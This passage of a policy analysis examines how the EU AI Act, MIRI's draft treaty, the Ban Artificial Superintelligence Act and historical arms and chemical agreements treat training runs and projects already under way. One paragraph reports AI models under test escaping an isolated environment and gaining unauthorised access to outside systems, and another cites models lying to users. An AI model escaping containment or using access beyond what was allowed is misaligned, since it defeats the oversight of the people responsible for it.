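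Providers of old models also get some relief that lasts beyond the two years. The Commission does not require them to retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" particular data, where they can no longer correct past actions, or where information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover. A provider can therefore meet the 2027 deadline with incomplete records, but it must disclose and justify each gap in its copyright policy and training summary. In its draft guidelines, the Commission had only acknowledged that compliance would be difficult, as the law firm Orrick shows in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

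### Run A and other unreleased models

If Run A's cutoff date had been 2 August 2025, its developer would have completed 60% of pretraining and released nothing by then. The finished model would not get the two-year period, because the Act gives it only to models released in the EU before that date, even though the Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of pretraining. A model that was fully trained but still in testing on 2 August would also not qualify, nor would one that had been on sale in the United States since June but reached the EU in September.

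Run A's developer could still continue training, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release from the Act (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The developer could finish pretraining in early September, spend as long as it liked on post-training, and begin to comply when it released the model. The EU could therefore manage without a rule for half-trained runs, but a ban on training needs one because it makes the run itself unlawful.

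The European Commission expects providers to notify it of some models before release. A provider has two weeks to do so after learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Because companies plan their computing needs in advance, the Commission wants them to estimate a model's training compute before pretraining begins. It asked companies to notify it by 16 August 2025 if they had trained a model above the threshold, were training one or planned to, and meant to release it in the EU after the cutoff. Run A, planned at 30 times the threshold, would clearly qualify.

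The notice must give the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. It is a simpler version of the baseline declaration described earlier, without a checkpoint hash or proof of progress. The Commission doesn't need either because no exemption depends on them. A government preparing a licensing ban could still use such notices to learn who was training what, and it would have them before anyone knew the terms of the exemption.

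Companies with unfinished models also got some informal help. The Commission invited any that expected difficulties to tell its AI Office, which supervises these models, how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration to companies that had never released a systemic-risk model in the EU, so that they could still launch on time. These newcomers were the most likely to need help, as they had no older model on the market and no existing compliance staff, but they could not rely on the promise in court.

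Run A's developer could also have tried to qualify. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Offering it to software developers through an API is enough. If the developer had offered its 60% checkpoint this way on 1 August, it could have argued that the remaining 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP was further development of a model already on the market. The Commission might have rejected this as a sham, but the guidelines set no minimum number of customers or minimum quality.

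Some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market. The Commission's examples include using a model in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. This stops a company from avoiding its duties by keeping a model in-house while its customers depend on it. But around a cutoff date, it also lets a company claim that an unreleased model was already in qualifying use, based on records that only the company holds. The test then loses the main advantage of relying on release, which is that outsiders can see it happen.

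### A year of duties without fines

The duties for new models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. It insisted that they were binding in the meantime. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It had announced that from August 2026 it would fine providers that were not fully compliant on that date, which suggests that a company could avoid most of the risk by complying before then.

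Simmons & Simmons warned that providers still faced some legal risk during the year, because private parties could sue over a new model from the first day. Clifford Chance reported that providers that had signed the code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties, could expect some leniency from the AI Office.

At least some companies seem to have treated the start of enforcement as the real deadline. A provider must publish its training summary no later than the day it releases the model in the EU. In December 2025, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an opinion piece from the digital policy group Open Future (2025), found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or the Mistral 3 models. All three companies had signed the code of practice. Open Future thought they might be delaying until August 2026, each waiting for another to publish first. It also suggested that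 they were reluctant to reveal how similar their training data was.

OpenAI's later documents fit the first explanation. GPT-5.2 reached the EU market on 11 December 2025, but version 1 of its training summary is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months later and three days before the Commission could impose fines. Version 1 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. These dates are hard to explain by chance, though two documents from one company cannot show how the industry behaved.

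The delay in enforcement also made the exemption less valuable. A provider that released a model on 1 August 2025 had two more years to comply than one that released a week later. But neither could be fined before August 2026, so the first provider gained only one extra year without fines.

### Did developers rush to release before the cutoff?

Developers released large models at much the same pace before and after 2 August 2025. In the months before, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available on 17 June and xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July. Afterwards, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models on 5 August, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and launched GPT-5 on 7 August. Gemini 3 followed in November, and the Mistral 3 models and GPT-5.2 came out in December.

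GPT-5 is the best evidence that developers did not rush to release models before the cutoff. It was OpenAI's most important release of the year, and it missed the cutoff by five days. OpenAI could probably have qualified with little effort by giving a few European business customers access the week before, but it either overlooked this option or did not consider it worthwhile. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its new generative AI model* described the launch as part of a race between technology giants to build the best assistant, and such competition probably influences launch dates more than the AI Act does.

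Claude Opus 4.1 is weaker evidence. Anthropic presented it as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, which was already on the market, so under the Commission's lifecycle rule it may have had the same deadline as the older model. If so, Anthropic would have gained nothing by releasing it four days earlier.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it brought a release forward because of the Act. One could have done so without it becoming known, since companies rarely explain their launch dates and a small early trial with European customers might never become public. A release in July would not prove a rush, because major models were appearing every few weeks anyway. The evidence rules out little more than an obvious rush to release models among the largest developers.

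The simplest explanation is that the exemption was not worth much. If complying with the duties costs $10 million for a large model, a company should spend no more than that to avoid them. In the earlier example of a licensing ban, a company would spend up to $2 billion, 200 times as much. The $10 million is only an illustration, but the duties consist mostly of documents, tests and security measures, and a large developer would do some of this work anyway.

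Exempting GPT-5 would also have saved OpenAI less than the model's full share of compliance costs, because OpenAI would soon release other models that had to comply and needed the staff and procedures anyway. Until mid-July 2025, companies also did not know how the Commission would treat modified models, or even whether the cutoff date would change. Simmons & Simmons reported on 1 July that governments and EU institutions were still discussing a postponement. A company that expected one had little reason to plan a launch around the original date.

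Frontier models go out of date quickly, and many of those released in mid-2025 will have left the market by August 2027. For these models, a two-year delay is close to a permanent exemption, which gave developers a reason to release before the cutoff. Even so, this was apparently not enough to make OpenAI release GPT-5 a week earlier.

Most of these reasons would disappear under a licensing ban. A government that considered frontier training dangerous enough to ban would probably not wait a year before enforcing the ban. An unlicensed company could not make a next model, so the need to comply for that model would no longer discourage a rush. Its last protected model would also become more valuable because the company could not make another. Only doubt about whether the date would hold might still restrain companies, but they could hardly count on a postponement when the consequences of being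 wrong were so serious.

The Act delays duties that any competent provider can eventually meet. OpenAI launched GPT-5 five days after the cutoff and so gave up at most one more year without fines, and it could avoid those fines by doing the required work. If a joint project held the only licence, a laboratory that missed the cutoff by five days might have no way to comply and could lose the right to finish or use its model.

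## What proposed AI bans say about current runs and models

No government has adopted a licensing ban on frontier training, so the rules for how one would take effect exist only in bills and draft treaties. These proposals are much more specific about which new training runs would be banned than about what would happen to runs already in progress.

### Training limits in MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a worldwide halt that could last for decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the halt, mainly by tracking AI chips and limiting the size of training runs.

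Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need the coalition's approval and supervision, and above 10²⁴ FLOP they could not train. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement gives a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Run A, the half-finished run described earlier, had used 180 times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit by its cutoff date. Its cluster can do 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

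Each signatory would promise not to conduct training above these limits or allow it within its jurisdiction. MIRI describes possible exemptions for narrow safety or medical work but none for runs in progress, so Run A would apparently have to stop as soon as the agreement bound its government.

Scher and colleagues are much more lenient toward existing models than toward current runs. They want people to keep using today's AI, and inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. All of these could stay in use, although each was trained with over ten times the computation allowed for any new model. MIRI's summary gives no date by which a model must exist to qualify and no end date for the exemption.

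The owner of a protected model could do little to improve it. MIRI's post-training ceiling is about 0.3% of the original computation for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The one-third test that the European Commission considered and dropped would have allowed a hundred times as much. But MIRI's ceiling seems to apply to each run separately, so the coalition would still have to add up the computation used in successive rounds.

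The agreement's hardware rules could also interrupt the use of a protected model. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into a monitored facility. A facility would have to shut if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing. A company might therefore hold a lawful model but have nowhere to run it at scale until its data centre passed inspection. Smaller clusters would be exempt, but at the speed per chip assumed earlier, 16 chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴.

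The coalition's technical body would update the limits as AI developed, and its director could change them in an emergency for up to 30 days without the approval of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. If a limit were lowered, a run that was lawful under the old limit could exceed the new one, and MIRI's summary leaves open whether the earlier approval would still protect it.

### Why MIRI wants to stop before dangerous models exist

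MIRI's lenient treatment of existing models depends on the halt coming early enough. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, a ban on training is no longer enough. Governments would then also have to control inference (the use of a finished model), which would require more invasive measures. The same would be true of a model that could do much of the work of AI research, since it could help find more efficient training methods that offset the restrictions on hardware.

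Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire such abilities, so Scher and colleagues prefer to set the limits low. They also expect delay to make any given limit less effective. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in under three years a developer could train a model as capable as the original GPT-4 within the 10²⁴ limit. The agreement would therefore restrict some AI research as well as large runs.

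Events in 2026 made it harder to assume that every finished model was safe to leave running. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts how OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In separate tests, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Both cases involved existing models, which a ban on new training would not affect, though neither was a catastrophe. An agreement signed in 2027 or 2028 might need a safety test for existing models, even if its drafters could plausibly leave one out in 2025.

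Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once, and they describe in an appendix how it could be staged. In the path MIRI outlines, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and research at home. They then disclose what their most important systems can do and notify each other of major training runs. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them only after these steps.

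This sequence would give inspectors a record of large runs before any limit applied, which would help with the problems of proof discussed earlier. It would also give developers a long warning. MIRI's outline includes no standstill during negotiations over the limits, so companies could keep starting and finishing larger runs, and the resulting models would presumably count as existing ones.

### A halt until the authority approves

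An earlier treaty draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closer to a rule for half-finished runs. Its Article IV uses the same limits of 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 10²³ FLOP for post-training. If a government discovers a run above these limits, it must halt the run and report it to the treaty's authority. The run may resume only with the authority's approval.

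The word "discovers" suggests that the drafters had secret runs in mind. But the clause would probably also cover Run A, even if it had been public knowledge for weeks when the treaty took effect, because the government would then know of an ongoing run above the limit.

Article IV sets no criteria for approving a resumption and no deadline for deciding. A planned run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless it asks for more time, but this rule doesn't obviously extend to a halted run. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the authority could grant exemptions by a two-thirds vote of its Executive Council for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A general-purpose model like Run A's would be hard to fit into that list.

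Article IV also does not require the developer to delete its checkpoint or hand it over, so a country that later broke the treaty could use it to resume training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that keeps its chips could build superintelligence quickly after abandoning an agreement, before others could intervene. If that country also had Run A's checkpoint, it would start with 60% of the pretraining done and need only 35 more days on the same cluster.

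### The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose the pause in advanced AI development described earlier and permanently ban superintelligence. Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Rep. Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard. The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year.

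In their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors call for an "immediate pause." If the pause begins when the bill becomes law, companies will have no time after enactment to finish current runs, though they will have had the months in which Congress debated the bill. The department would not yet exist on the first day, so another agency would have to find out which runs were in progress and check that they had stopped.

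The Standard reports that during the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The article mentions no exception for work under way. Run A, at 18 times the threshold, would have to stop at once, and its developer could not sell access to the checkpoint. Company B from the first section, which had finished pretraining and was doing post-training, would also have to stop. Company C could not release the finished model it had been using internally. Whether it could keep using the model internally would depend on how the bill defines deployment.

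A company that had released the same model a day earlier could apparently keep it on the market. The Act would therefore grandfather models released before the pause starts, and the owner of an unreleased model could qualify by releasing it at any time before then.

The Act is looser than MIRI's agreement for new models, since its threshold is ten times higher, but stricter for existing ones. MIRI's agreement would let the owner of a large existing model fine-tune it with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. The Act's pause would forbid any fine-tuning of a model whose original training had passed 10²⁵ operations. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous ability. The new department is supposed to supervise such removals, but it could not do so until it was running.

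### Casar's assurance about ChatGPT

Casar told reporters that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. This fits a pause that bars unreleased systems and leaves released ones in service. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind ChatGPT, but during the pause customers would keep the last version released, without further improvements to the model.

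Other parts of the bill weaken this assurance. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a separate ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, help design biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and modify their own functions. Some models on the market may already meet this description. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current models tended to lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, and the bill's sponsors argue in their press release that AI can already create new viruses. If the ban on precursors applies to released models, the most capable versions of ChatGPT could be among the first affected.

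The definition of superintelligence also affects whether a ban would cover existing models. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, issued before the bill itself, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September the sponsors were describing superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The later wording is less likely to cover existing models, because a system that only matches human performance at many tasks would no longer qualify on that basis.

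Even a model outside both bans would not be guaranteed to stay in service. The department could order a potentially dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies would also need government authorisation to distribute advanced models. This rule might require owners of old models to apply once the pause ended, or it might cover only new models. Casar's promise is most reliable for ordinary models during the pause.

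### Charters, surrender and the end of the pause

Only companies with a federal charter could build advanced AI, and regulators could inspect their systems and premises and question their staff without restriction. Scripps News reports that a company that broke the law could lose its charter and have to hand its technology to the government for destruction. The government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide. The sponsors also mention a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

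Because these are penalties, they would not require a company that stopped its run on time to give up the checkpoint. The exception is superintelligence, whose destruction the department would supervise. It is unclear what a law-abiding developer may do with a partly trained model in the meantime, or whether the developer would be compensated for the lost work.

The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. The Standard mentions no date for either condition, and a new department can take years to fill its posts. An administration that disliked the law could not end the pause by understaffing the department, because that would prolong it. Companies would then have a strong interest in getting the department to work quickly.

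Run A's developer could still have trouble afterwards. Roll Call reports that the new rules would require companies to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. Run A is already 60% complete, so its developer can no longer submit a plan before starting. The department would have to treat the remaining 40% as new development or make the developer start again.

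Sanders proposed a different end condition in March 2026, in a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. The moratorium would last until Congress passed AI legislation expressly ending it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The newspaper quotes the bill as covering the construction or upgrading of "new" projects, but congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) summarises it as a ban on starting or continuing construction, which would also stop a half-built data centre. As with Run A, the question is whether the ban covers work already under way, and the answer could depend on the word "new".

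### Proposals that restrict release or leave the changeover open

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, restricts deployment, so it would not interrupt training runs already under way. Congress Docket gives its threshold as more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Run A had already passed that threshold, but its developer could finish training and then take part in the federal testing programme before releasing the model. The bill's effect on a model already on the market depends largely on whether continuing to offer it counts as deploying it.

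The testing programme is partly preparation for stricter rules. According to Congress.wiki's copy of the bill, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, and the options studied would include nationalisation. Developers would have about a year's notice that stricter rules might follow, and training would remain lawful during that time.

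The best-known call for a pause, an open letter published in March 2023 by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, had no legal force. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. This would have interrupted runs in progress but would not have affected GPT-4 itself. Because the letter defined its limit by ability, a developer in the middle of a run might not have known whether its model would exceed that limit.

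Other proposals from 2023 focused on the permanent regime. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Because the ban applied to development, it would naturally cover a run in progress unless the parties exempted it. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be a single international project and the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. The proposal expressly left out the detailed rules for enforcing a ban on everyone else's large training runs, which would include the terms on which the project might take over a half-trained model.

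Under MIRI's agreement, the halt would come before any joint project. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as the immediate solution because nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, whoever builds them. They list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt, perhaps decades later. By then, Run A's checkpoint would probably have little technical value.

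### The dispute over stopping at once

Supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act argue that the danger is already visible. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office points to the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and complains that companies have not acted on their earlier promises to halt if their technology outran their safeguards. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill in statements quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Casar is also worried about AI systems that build their successors without human help. If AI systems are close to doing that, even one more generation of models could matter, and letting current runs finish would produce one.

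The main objection is that other countries would keep developing AI. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that Rep. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, doubted China would follow if the United States limited itself, and that President Trump thought further restrictions would make America less competitive. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, which favours an enforceable deal with China, withheld its endorsement and called for a more measured approach.

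Casar replies that a domestic pause would show China that the United States was serious about a treaty. He also argues that it would slow Chinese developers directly, because they train their models on the output of American ones, the distillation described earlier. This argument has some force, but released American models would stay available under the Act, so foreign developers could keep learning from them and would lose only the better models that would have followed.

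Scher and colleagues, who want a much longer halt than Casar does, partly support the objection. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by both countries, without worldwide enforcement, might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. The case for stopping Run A immediately is therefore considerably stronger if similar runs abroad have to stop too.

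The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of September 2026. Its sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if the Democrats won control, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and the November elections gave them that chance. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, thought the bill was gaining momentum but that moderate Democrats' support remained uncertain. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027 and could then add a clause for runs in progress and a date before which a model must have been on the market.

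The table compares the terms of the main proposals. "Open" marks a point that the text, or the published description of it, leaves unsettled.

| Proposal | Trigger | Date | Current runs | Existing models | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP or post-training above 10²³ | When the agreement binds; no separate cutoff | Stop; no exception described | Stay in use, with little further training | None for models; the halt lasts until AI development is safe |
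| If Anyone Builds It's Article IV | The same limits | Open | Halt; resume only with approval | Open | Open |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training took at least 10²⁵ operations | Immediate, according to its sponsors | Stop; no exception reported | Released models apparently stay, unmodified; others stay unreleased | Pause ends once the department has staff and rules; later status of old models open |
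| S. 2938 | Deployment without compliance, above 10²⁶ operations | Open | May continue | Open | Open |
| 2023 open letter | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediate | Stop | Unaffected | At least six months |

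## How earlier bans treated work already under way

The proposed AI bans mostly don't settle what happens to work in progress, but governments have dealt with this problem before, with half-built battleships, missile silos and chemical factories, and with interrupted virus experiments. A 2026 bill would also cover half-built data centres.

### Fifteen unfinished warships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new fleets of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). On 12 November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap all 15 capital ships that his country was building. According to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the United States had already spent more than $330 million on them and had done from 60% to over 80% of the work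 on some. Hughes admitted that stopping would mean heavy losses, but he wanted to stop because every ship that one country finished would lead a rival to build another. At 60% complete, Run A is comparable to the more advanced ships on his list.

Hughes counted unfinished work generously. Japan's seven ships "under construction" included two that had no keel yet, only some assembled material. Britain's four new ships were little more than orders, but the proposal credited Britain with giving up 172,000 tons. The naval history site Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that Britain had formalised these orders a few weeks earlier purely as bargaining chips, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for the ships. In a negotiated ban, a government gets credit for whatever it agrees to stop, so it has a reason to formally start projects it doesn't intend to finish. Governments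 could do the same with training runs if they negotiated a halt by comparing the runs each would give up.

For smaller warships, Hughes proposed that a country could finish any cruiser, destroyer, submarine or aircraft carrier whose keel it had laid by 11 November 1921. That was the day before his speech, so nobody could lay a keel in response. He also wanted to forbid countries to make parts for replacement ships before authorising the ships themselves, which would have stopped navies from stockpiling hull sections and engines. But the New Zealand delegate, Salmond (1922), reported to his government in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the conference could not agree on total numbers of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Navies could therefore go on building them.

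The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists by name every capital ship that each country could keep. With a few exceptions, the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, "built or building". They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make these ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them. The treaty specifies what to remove, including the guns, the ammunition, the radio equipment and either the side armour or the main engines.

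The Washington Naval Treaty took effect only on 17 August 1923, after all five countries had ratified it. According to the Naval Historical Center, the United States stopped work on its six Lexington-class battlecruisers in February 1922 and cancelled four of them in August 1923. Until then it still had the hulls and could have resumed work if another country had refused to ratify.

### What it cost to keep one battleship

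Hughes had listed the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as launched but unfinished, and therefore due for scrapping. The Japanese delegation replied that the navy had commissioned her a few weeks before the conference. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, adds that schoolchildren's donations had paid for much of the ship, so scrapping her would have severely hurt public morale. The dispute was partly about whether the ship was finished, which anyone could check by visiting her, and partly about naval power. Hughes had meant each of the three navies to keep one battleship designed with the lessons of the 1916 Battle of Jutland, but keeping *Mutsu* as well as her sister ship *Nagato* would give Japan two.

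The talks were deadlocked by 30 November. Hughes, Arthur Balfour for Britain and Admiral Kato for Japan then settled the matter in private meetings between 12 and 14 December. Japan kept *Mutsu* and gave up the older *Settsu*. The United States could complete two of its 15 unfinished ships if it scrapped the old *North Dakota* and *Delaware*. The official statement of 15 December, reprinted in the newspaper report *Smaller Navies*, named the two as *Colorado* and *Washington* and put them at about 90% complete. The Americans later substituted *West Virginia* for *Washington* because Hughes suggested completing the ship they had spent the most on. The navy sank the unfinished *Washington* in gunnery and explosives tests in 1924.

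Britain had no comparable ship to finish. Balfour asked to build two of the huge ships it had ordered but not begun, and Hughes negotiated him down to two new ships of at most 35,000 tons each. Britain had to scrap four older battleships once the new ones were ready. So Britain, which had the least work under way, was the only country allowed to begin new capital ships at once, despite a general ten-year ban.

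*Mutsu* displaced 33,800 tons. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* lists the two American ships at 32,600 tons each. Together, the two American and two British ships could total 135,200 tons, four times as much as *Mutsu*, the exception that prompted them. The older ships scrapped in return offset much of this tonnage, but they were also the least useful ships in each fleet.

The treaty made a smaller exception for the British battlecruiser *Renown*. Countries generally could not change the side armour or main guns of the ships they kept, but Britain had begun altering *Renown*'s armour and then suspended the work. The treaty allowed the navy to finish these alterations, but gave Britain no general right to improve its fleet.

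### Battlecruiser hulls as aircraft carriers

Article IX of the treaty let each country convert two capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them, whether or not the ships were finished. The stated reason was to save money. Each converted carrier could displace up to 33,000 tons, rather than the normal limit of 27,000, but still had to fit within the country's total allowance for carriers.

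Of its 15 unfinished ships, the United States converted two battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, completed two battleships, and scrapped or sank the other 11. Japan chose to convert the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but an earthquake wrecked *Amagi* in 1923, so Japan converted the battleship *Kaga* instead.

The carriers proved more important than anyone had reason to assume in 1922. *Akagi* and *Kaga* both took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. The historian Ernest May, in his foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), recounts Hedley Bull's argument that the limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines. Salmond saw part of the problem at the time, complaining that the treaty restricted the battleship but left aircraft, its most formidable future enemy, free to develop. Navies would probably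 have developed carriers without the treaty, but conversion gave them large ones sooner and at lower cost.

### Missile silos "under active construction"

Fifty years later, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other finish the missile launchers they had begun building. They signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May 1972 as a result of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as essentially a holding action, intended to limit competition while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement.

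Each side promised not to start building additional fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972. In a separate statement, they agreed that either side could complete launchers "under active construction" on the day of signature. Neither text defines active construction. An excavation with nobody working on it might not qualify, but the wording doesn't specify how many workers or how much concrete would be enough.

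The two dates also left a gap of five weeks. The main text did not forbid a country from starting a silo in mid-June, but the statement did not clearly allow the country to finish it. The two delegations had agreed to a standstill from the date of signature, although the agreement took effect only on 3 October. The standstill did not resolve the problem, because it covered only actions that the agreement would forbid once in force.

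For missile submarines, the negotiators counted finished and unfinished boats together. The starting figures, which covered launchers "operational and under construction", were 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. The United States could increase to 710 and the Soviet Union to 950, but only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. Counting unfinished boats avoided a separate rule for them, but it made the total depend on how many boats were in the shipyards.

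This was hard to check because each side had to rely on its own satellites and other remote means. The agreement banned deliberate concealment but did not require either side to change its current construction practices. A shipyard that already worked under a roof could apparently continue. The American delegation stressed that the verification rules also applied to the places where submarines were fitted out or berthed, but it could do so only in a statement of its own.

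The delegations also disagreed about whether allies' submarines counted. The Soviet side claimed the right to build more if America's NATO allies expanded their fleets beyond the submarines they had in service or under construction when the agreement was signed. The Americans rejected this, and both sides repeated their positions on the day they signed. They also could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", although one article forbade them to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones.

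American critics then accused the Soviet Union of breaking the agreement by building more silos after the deadline. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* discusses this allegation. The Soviet government explained that the silos housed launch-control facilities, not missiles, and the American government eventually accepted this. The two kinds of silo could look much the same from above early in construction, so satellite photographs of a large hole did not prove which kind the Soviet Union was building.

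The agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which were easy to count, but allowed both sides to modernise and replace the missiles. They fitted many missiles with several warheads each, so the number of warheads grew considerably while the number of launchers hardly changed. A cap on pretraining that did not limit reinforcement learning would have a similar weakness.

### Chemical factories in a national plan

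The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It required countries to freeze their production and consumption at roughly 1986 levels and then reduce them. This was a problem for countries with half-built factories, because a factory that had produced nothing in 1986 did not raise its country's baseline.

Article 2(6) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* let a country add the output of factories it had not yet finished to its 1986 production figure. The factories had to be under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, the day the protocol was signed, and provided for in national legislation before 1 January 1987. A government could still have rushed to sign a contract in the summer of 1987, but it would have been too late to pass the necessary law. The country also had to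 complete the factories by the end of 1990, and their output could not raise its annual consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

The negotiators wrote this paragraph for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 already included new production capacity. The text does not name the country, but few others could have met all the conditions. For a population of 280 million, about that of the Soviet Union at the time, the consumption limit was 140,000 tonnes a year, weighted by each chemical's effect on ozone.

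The exception raised a country's baseline, so its effect shrank as the limits tightened. Suppose a country produced 100,000 tonnes in 1986 and had a factory under construction that would add 20,000. Its baseline would be 120,000 tonnes. When the protocol later required a 50% cut from the baseline, the country could produce 60,000 tonnes instead of 50,000. The unfinished factory would then add only 10,000 tonnes to the country's allowance, and under a complete ban it would add nothing.

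The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. A factory finished at the last permitted moment would have had about five years of lawful production for ordinary uses. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and closed its remaining CFC production in 2000, with foreign governments helping to pay. The exception for unfinished factories did not prevent governments from adopting a much stricter rule in 1992, but it had encouraged a country to finish factories that it soon had to close.

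### Virus experiments stopped partway

In 2014, the US government used its control of research funding to interrupt gain-of-function research, which here means changing a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous or more contagious. On 17 October, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House announced a pause in new funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked researchers already doing these experiments to stop voluntarily while experts assessed the risks.

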